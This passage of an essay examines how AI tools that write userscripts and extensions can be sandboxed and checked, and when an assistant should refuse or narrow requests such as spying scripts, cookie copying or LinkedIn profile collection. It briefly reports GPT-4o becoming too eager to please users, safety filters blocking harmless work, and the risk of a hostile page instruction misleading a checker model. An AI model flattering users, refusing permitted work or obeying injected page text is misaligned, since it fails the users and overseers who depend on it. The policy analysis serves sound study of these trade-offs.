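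Sun's own tool, Injectra, instead runs arbitrary code, including code written by a model, inside desktop programs built with web technology. It worked in all 38 programs Sun tried on a Mac. People evidently want to change software whose makers planned no safe way to do so, and general-purpose code is the easiest way to let them.

Browsers already let an extension include a sandboxed page, which would allow stricter confinement. Mozilla requires this page to be isolated from the rest of the extension. A tool could read the order table with fixed, tested code, pass only the rows to generated code in the sandboxed page, and accept only text in return. The generated code would have no access to the shop's page or the user's session. The tool would still have to block the sandboxed page's network access and check the returned text. None of the products described here seems to work this way, and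 this design would suit calculations much better than changes to a page's layout.

### Checking the code before handing it over

A tool can check generated code before the user runs it. For a userscript, the simplest check needs no AI model. A short program could read the header, compare the match rule with the page the user had open when making the request, and flag every special function, outside library and `@connect` line. This would catch the broad order-history script, but not a malicious script with a header that requests little access.

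Static analysers such as CoCo look at the code itself. CoCo found flaws in the extensions that Liu and colleagues tested even though every prompt had asked for secure code, which is a good reason to run such a tool after the model has written the code.

Some coding products already scan code before release. Replit's *September 26, 2025* (2025) describes a new scan for malicious files and vulnerabilities that runs before a user publishes an app. The user can turn it off, and a non-programmer might do so if the scan kept them from getting a working app.

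*VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) describes a stricter gate that blocks publication when a project fails its checks for problems such as passwords left in the code, private files in the package and loosely specified dependencies. Xie built it after a packaging mistake led Anthropic to publish about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code in March 2026. In a test on eight small projects made for the purpose, VibeGuard gave 17 correct detections, two false alarms and no misses. It passed the one clean project and blocked the other seven.

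Those figures are weak evidence of how well VibeGuard would work on ordinary code, because Xie planted the problems that the tool was built to find and treats the recall as an upper bound. VibeGuard also doesn't examine what a script does on a web page. It could catch a loosely specified library in an extension, but it would not flag a script that copied bank transactions to another site. Xie's most useful suggestion for non-programmers is to let the AI assistant run the scan itself before it proposes publishing. Xie argues that when nobody reads the code, "security enforcement that depends on human review is not enforcement at all".

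A checker can find out what code does by running it somewhere harmless. *JavaSith* (Cohen, 2025) describes a tool that runs browser extensions in an imitation browser and records each attempt to read cookies or contact a server. The tool can simulate the user opening Facebook, and it can move the clock forward to trigger code that waits for days. A small AI model on the user's computer then reads the findings and summarises the risk. A simple extension that added a button to Gmail took under five seconds to run, and the model's summary took up to a minute.

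JavaSith flagged code resembling a malicious update to the Cyberhaven extension, which had stolen cookies from Facebook users. But detecting it was easier than detecting a new attack would be, because the server's address was already on the tool's list of malicious addresses. Cohen's evidence comes from case studies of known attacks, which can't show how often the tool would miss a new one or raise a false alarm. Cohen also treats the model's summary as an aid and always presents it with the recorded evidence, which is wise because a model can misread code and the user may not be able to tell.

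A second model could also check a userscript against the original request. It should see the request and the code but not the captured page, because a hostile instruction there might mislead it too. In November 2025, jmadeano wrote that Tweeks could have a model judge each result, confirm that the script had picked the right page elements and test it in a browser, but that this would take about five minutes. Tweeks chose a faster process, and one user reported waiting 60 to 100 seconds for each attempt. At the time, the company had no automatic way to tell whether a script did what the user had asked.

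In January 2026, Tweeks began checking whether a request is feasible on the page. The user now gets a script, a script with a warning about its limitations, or an explanation of why the change isn't possible. This should reduce the number of scripts that do nothing without warning. A script that does what the user asked and also copies the page would presumably still pass the check, because the request was feasible.

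Checks can also go out of date. Tweeks has a guard against runaway scripts, and a user can exempt a script from it. Since June, the exemption has stayed in place when the script is updated. This saves the user from approving the same script again, but it also exempts code written after they granted the exemption.

### The cost of narrow code

Code with narrow limits breaks more easily. A Tweeks user asked for a script that would highlight one person's name in discussions on Hacker News. Two attempts seemed to do nothing, and the user saw no error message. jmadeano found that the script had never run because its match rule ended in `item?id=*`, a form that some browsers don't support. Shortening the ending to `item*` fixed it.

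Missing permissions can cause similar trouble. Extension.js, a tool for building extensions, adds the `tabs` permission during development, so an extension that uses the permission without requesting it works in testing but breaks once it is packaged. In Greasemonkey, a leftover `@grant none` cancels every other grant in the header. Requesting every permission from the start avoids most such errors, which is probably one reason the permission lists in headers get longer.

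If the shop is a single-page application, the order-history script could fail because of its path. The man might open the home page and click through to his orders without loading a new page, and a script limited to `/orders*` would never start. Changing the rule to `https://shop.example/*` would fix this. The wider rule lets the script see what he types at the checkout, but it weakens security less than it seems to, because a script on the orders page can already request the rest of the site. A narrow path mainly protects against mistakes and is much less valuable than the limit to one site, so an assistant can reasonably give it up for reliability.

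Broad scripts can also interfere with captcha pages, which check whether a visitor is human. One person in the launch thread often had to turn off their userscript extension for this reason. Tweeks says it has not run on captcha pages since May 2026.

The greater danger is that repeated failures lead users to allow everything. For scripts that can't list all their domains, Tampermonkey's documentation recommends `@connect *`, which adds a button for allowing every domain. Someone who has already dismissed several dialogs will be tempted to press it. Nobody seems to have measured how often users of AI-written scripts do this.

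People who can't program tend to ask the AI again after an error instead of looking for the cause, so the assistant's next answer matters a lot. If the man reports that his button hasn't appeared, the assistant should first extend the rule from the orders page to the rest of the shop, and tell him about the change. A rule for every website would probably make the button appear too, and he would be unlikely to notice the difference.

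## Which requests should an assistant refuse?

A narrow match rule protects only the person who runs a script. If a man asks for a script that secretly sends him his partner's messages, the assistant has to decide whether to write it at all.

Few requests are this clear. Some affect only the user, some put the user's accounts at risk, and some affect people who have no say. An assistant has much more reason to refuse when the code would harm other people.

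### The published rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a policy listing what people may not do with the company's AI. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and was last changed in December 2024.

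None of the three policies mentions userscripts or browser extensions, so applying them takes some interpretation. They also set rules for users, not for the assistant. A person who breaks them can lose access to the service, but the assistant may still need to question a request that breaks no rule. Anthropic's policy also covers people who use Claude through another company's product, which would include an AI customisation tool built on Claude.

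| Request | Direct rule | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Hide parts of a page or export one's own data | Anthropic forbids getting around other services' terms | Probably not meant for harmless changes to a page |
| Copy one's own session cookie to another server | None that clearly applies | Decline the copying and offer another way |
| Remove a site's security protections | Anthropic forbids bypassing security controls without authorisation | Unclear when the change affects only the user's own browser |
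| Collect people's profiles | All three companies restrict this, in different terms | Depends on the data, the purpose and who receives it |
| Secretly monitor someone on a shared computer | All three forbid it | Refuse |
| Post automatically | All three forbid spam | One scheduled post is not spam |
| Buy automatically against a shop's rules | Anthropic forbids getting around the shop's terms | OpenAI's and Google's rules apply if there is fraud or illegality |

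OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which bears more directly on refusals because it describes how the company's models should behave. A new version, released on 29 October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has five core values, including minimising harm and supporting people's ability to make their own decisions. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that these values often conflict. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show a model what to do in difficult cases.

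OpenAI's *Model Spec* contains some rules that no user can override. Mowshowitz reports that the new version puts more emphasis on using these rules to prevent illegal acts and the exposure of private information, and that the "red lines" are unchanged. In the *Model Spec* (2025), these include a ban on helping with mass surveillance, but a script on one laptop is nowhere near that scale. Anthropic's equivalent, the Claude Constitution, relies more on character than on rules, according to Mowshowitz.

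### Requests that affect only the user

If a user wants a script that hides a sidebar, darkens a page, enlarges the font or exports their own orders, an assistant should write it without asking why, because the question would waste the user's time.

A few of these changes affect the website's owner. In the Tweeks launch thread, a commenter asked whether the tool took control and revenue away from sites. jmadeano conceded that a user who hides an ad costs the site money, but said that many people only want to move a sidebar or make a button easier to find. He also said that removing login walls, which block a page until the visitor signs in, was one of his old hobbies.

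Anthropic forbids behaviour that would "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". Read literally, this rule could cover an ad-hiding script if the site's terms ban ad blockers. But it appears in a section about fraudulent, abusive and predatory practices, so Anthropic probably had more serious behaviour in mind. The rule more plausibly covers a script that gets past a login wall, because the wall is arguably a guardrail. OpenAI and Google have no general rule about other sites' terms.

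Scripts that move money need more care, even if the money belongs to the user. The script that calculates the woman's monthly total only reads her transactions, but she might next ask for one that pays her bills. OpenAI forbids people from automating high-stakes financial actions without human review. Its rule doesn't mention household bills, but sending payments unattended seems close to what it forbids. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's new Model Spec in which an agent pays invoices automatically unless the recipient's bank details have changed, in which case it asks first. A userscript could fill in the payment form and leave her to check and submit it.

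### Requests that expose the user's own accounts

People sometimes have a harmless reason to copy a session cookie to another server, like the farming-game players on Greasy Fork.

The usage policies don't clearly cover a player who shares access to their own account, because they mostly protect other people. OpenAI, for example, forbids breaking into "another's system or property". The Model Spec seems to favour a warning over a refusal. Mowshowitz summarises OpenAI's position as saying that a model should tell people when they are making a mistake but not substitute its own judgement for theirs.

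An assistant can reasonably help with a risky script when the user understands what they are agreeing to. It can explain in one sentence that anyone who receives a session cookie may be able to use the account without the password. But a non-programmer would rarely think of copying a session cookie on their own, so someone who asks for a script that sends theirs to a particular address may be following a scammer's instructions. The assistant should ask who gave them the address and what they are trying to achieve.

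An assistant can usually offer a safer alternative. The farming script could run in an open tab on the player's own computer, which would be less convenient but would keep the login there. Unless the user gives a convincing reason why nothing else works, the assistant should leave out the code that copies the cookie and write the rest.

Requests to remove a site's security protections are similar, because there is often a safer way, such as opening a new tab, which several developers suggested in the Amazon task. Anthropic forbids bypassing security controls without authorisation, except for security work on systems the user owns or operates. It is unclear whether that exception applies here, because the user owns the browser but not the website. An assistant should look for a solution that leaves the protection on, and should not write code that removes protections from every site.

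The rule is clearer when an employee asks for a script to get around the company's monitoring or login checks on a work computer. Anthropic's policy specifically mentions both monitoring tools and authentication systems, so such a script breaks the policy unless the employer has agreed.

### Requests that affect other people

The strongest case for refusal is a script that secretly monitors people. A script that records what people type on a shared computer, for example, could capture a partner's passwords and private messages. Google forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and OpenAI forbids monitoring people's private information without their authorisation.

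Anthropic forbids tools that monitor a device without the authorisation of the system's owner. A man who owns a shared laptop could argue that this rule permits a script that monitors it. But a second Anthropic rule forbids tracking a person's online activities or communications without that person's consent, and it applies whoever owns the laptop.

Requests from parents who want to monitor a child are harder to judge, and none of the three policies makes an explicit exception for them. Many people would accept some supervision of a seven-year-old but object to secretly reading a sixteen-year-old's messages. An assistant could offer a script that blocks certain sites and displays a notice but does not copy anything the child writes.

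Whether automated posting is useful or abusive depends on how much a script posts and whether it disguises who is posting. A club secretary might want to publish the same announcement in three groups she runs, and the assistant could write a script that fills in the three posts and lets her submit each one. All three companies forbid spam and deception, which rules out a script that posts fake reviews from several accounts.

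Whether an assistant should refuse to automate a purchase depends more on the shop's rules. If a shop limits customers to two tickets, a script that gets around the limit takes tickets from other buyers. Such a script breaks Anthropic's rule about other services' terms. OpenAI has no equivalent rule, but its bans on fraud and illicit activities would apply to some purchases. Google forbids interference with other companies' services, which might cover a script that floods a shop with requests. An assistant can still help by writing a script that tells the user when tickets go on sale.

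### The LinkedIn script

One borderline case is the LinkedIn script from the Tweeks launch post, which sends authors' data to a server to keep track of "cool people". jmadeano showed it only in a video, whereas the other examples came with links to try them. The post doesn't specify which data the script collects or who runs the server, and both matter a great deal in deciding whether an assistant should refuse.

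The script would break OpenAI's policy if it collected "private or sensitive information" without the post authors' authorisation. The name and job title on a public post probably don't qualify, but an email address visible only to someone's contacts might. OpenAI also forbids classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits. Taken literally, this would ban a list of cool people, but it would also ban many ordinary address books, so OpenAI presumably didn't intend the literal reading.

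Anthropic forbids combining personal data from several sources into profiles for sale or disclosure without people's consent, when this serves another prohibited use. That rule doesn't cover a private list made from one website, but Anthropic also forbids collecting non-public contact details without permission and tracking someone's online activities without consent. The script might also break LinkedIn's terms, so the assistant should check them before writing it. Google's rule depends on whether the law requires consent, which could differ between a private list and a company's sales database.

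The assistant should therefore find out a few things first:

- Who runs the server, and who will be able to read the data?
- Which details does the user need, and do they want them for a few chosen people or for everyone whose post appears?
- What will the user do with the list?

The assistant may learn the most from the question about the server when the user is a non-programmer, who is unlikely to have set one up and may have been given the address by an employer, an online course or a stranger. The user can answer it without understanding the code.

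If the user only wants to remember people whose posts they liked, the script doesn't need a server. It could add a "Save" button to each post and store the author's name, a link and the user's note in the browser. The user would then choose each person, and the script could not quietly build up a file on everybody they scroll past.

If a salesperson instead wants every author's contact details in the company's database, the assistant should decline to collect them automatically and could suggest LinkedIn's own contact or export features. If the user wants a record of everything a former partner posts, the assistant should refuse. The code for these three requests could be very similar, so the assistant has to ask what the user wants it for.

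### How often do assistants refuse?

The usage policies don't give figures for how often models comply with forbidden requests or refuse permitted ones. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) also reports significant gaps between developers' published guidelines and their models' behaviour. It gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too eager to please users, although the Spec discouraged this. A model with that fault might accept a weak excuse for a spying script, but the example did not involve code.

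The tests of browser code described earlier checked for security flaws, not refusals, but ChromeSecBench provides a little indirect evidence about refusals. Each of its nine models wrote at least one flawed extension for half or more of the six requests about logins, so none of them refused all work involving logins. However, the requests described ordinary extensions and the models are old, so the result doesn't show how today's assistants respond to a request for hidden monitoring.

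There is also some evidence that safety filters block legitimate work. In tests by Wu and colleagues, none of the tasks on which Anthropic's filters blocked Claude Fable 5 involved a harmful request. Anthropic acknowledges that a block doesn't by itself mean that a user has broken its policy. People whose security work triggers its cyber filters can apply for adjusted access, but somebody who wants a small script for a shopping site is unlikely to apply.

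None of this gives a refusal rate for current assistants. A rate for obvious malware requests would be a poor substitute, because a mail backup and a spying script can use the same code. Researchers could test whether assistants distinguish the two by using pairs of requests that differ only in whose account the script reads and whether that person knows. A good assistant would help with the backup and refuse to write the spying script. An assistant that refused both would look safe on a test containing only harmful requests.

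The number of harmless requests also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and an assistant refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. It would refuse 90 harmful requests and 495 harmless ones, so about 85% of its refusals would be mistakes. Those mistakes might well be justified if the assistant prevented 90 cases of spying, but accepting them would be absurd if most of the harmful requests only risked breaking a page layout.

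### The case for refusing

A refusal has more effect on a non-programmer than on a programmer. Someone who can write JavaScript doesn't need an assistant to record what people type on a page, but a jealous partner who can't program might give up, or at least have to search for a ready-made tool.

Non-programmers may also fail to see who a script could hurt. The salesperson might think of the LinkedIn script as a way to save typing and never consider that it copies other people's details to a server. If the assistant explains this, the salesperson might change the request. But if the salesperson still wants the script after the warning, the people on the list still haven't consented or had a chance to object.

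The argument for refusing is much weaker when the user is the only person at risk. If a user understands that a script could expose their shopping account and accepts the risk, refusing overrides their decision about their own account. It is harder to tell whether a non-programmer really understands the risk, which favours explaining it clearly and offering a safer version before refusing.

### The case against refusing

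Most of the code in question has ordinary uses. Many helpful scripts read a page, save text or submit a form, and an assistant that refused every script with these abilities could not write the order-history exporter. If it refused requests containing words such as "cookie" or "LinkedIn", it would also fail to help people who want to hide cookie banners or enlarge the text on LinkedIn.

People also have a strong claim to control their own browsers. OpenAI's 2025 Spec describes the assistant as a tool for empowering users and aims to give them as much freedom as is safe. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that AI's benefits should not be limited to a few people. If assistants refuse too readily, only programmers will be able to change the websites they use.

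A user who is refused might install a stranger's script instead. This is a good reason to help someone who wants to hide an ad or darken a page, because a script written for them that runs only on the pages it needs is probably safer. It does not justify helping someone spy on a partner. The partner gains nothing from the spy having a safer script, and some people who are refused will not look for another one. Users' control over their own browsers does not justify spying either, because other people's private messages do not become the user's property by appearing on the user's screen.

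### Asking, narrowing and declining a part

An assistant can ask what a script is for, offer a version with less access, or leave out the harmful part, rather than write everything or refuse everything. The new Model Spec supports some of this. Mowshowitz reports that, under the Spec, models should ask for clarification when necessary or offer safer alternatives. According to KIberblick, they should ask or state their assumptions when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be costly.

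The assistant should ask about a request only when the answer could change what it writes. If someone wants a script that forwards every message, it could ask, "Is this your own account, and where should the copies go?" A person backing up their own mail can answer easily. The assistant doesn't need to ask this about a script that changes the colour of the inbox.

Because users can lie, the assistant should prefer a version of the script that would do less harm if what the user says were false. For example, a man who wants to read his partner's mail can claim that the account is his. For a mail backup, the script could save messages to a file when the user clicks a button and show a notice while it works. This suits an honest user but is much less useful to someone who wants new messages sent to him secretly for months. But it doesn't stop him from saving the mail once while he is at the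 laptop.

When the assistant leaves something out, it has to tell the user. A non-programmer cannot tell from the code that the cookie-copying part is missing, and may spend an evening trying to fix the script. The 2025 Spec told models to say explicitly when they could not carry out an instruction, and then to attempt the rest. For the LinkedIn script, the assistant could write, "I've added a button that saves people you choose. I haven't made it collect everyone automatically, because they haven't agreed to that."

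A user can also try to get the missing part in a later request. Someone might ask for a script that saves everything typed on a page, then for one that uploads a file, and finally for help running both without a visible button. Each piece has legitimate uses, so the assistant needs to consider the whole conversation. If the user starts a new chat for each piece, the assistant may not see the connection.

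The company behind the assistant may be able to see more than the assistant can. Anthropic monitors for violations and can limit or suspend accounts, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes using both automated systems and human review. Such monitoring can intrude on the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong, because it can involve reading their requests. The company also cannot recall a script already running on someone's computer, so the assistant should settle any serious doubt about consent before it writes the code.
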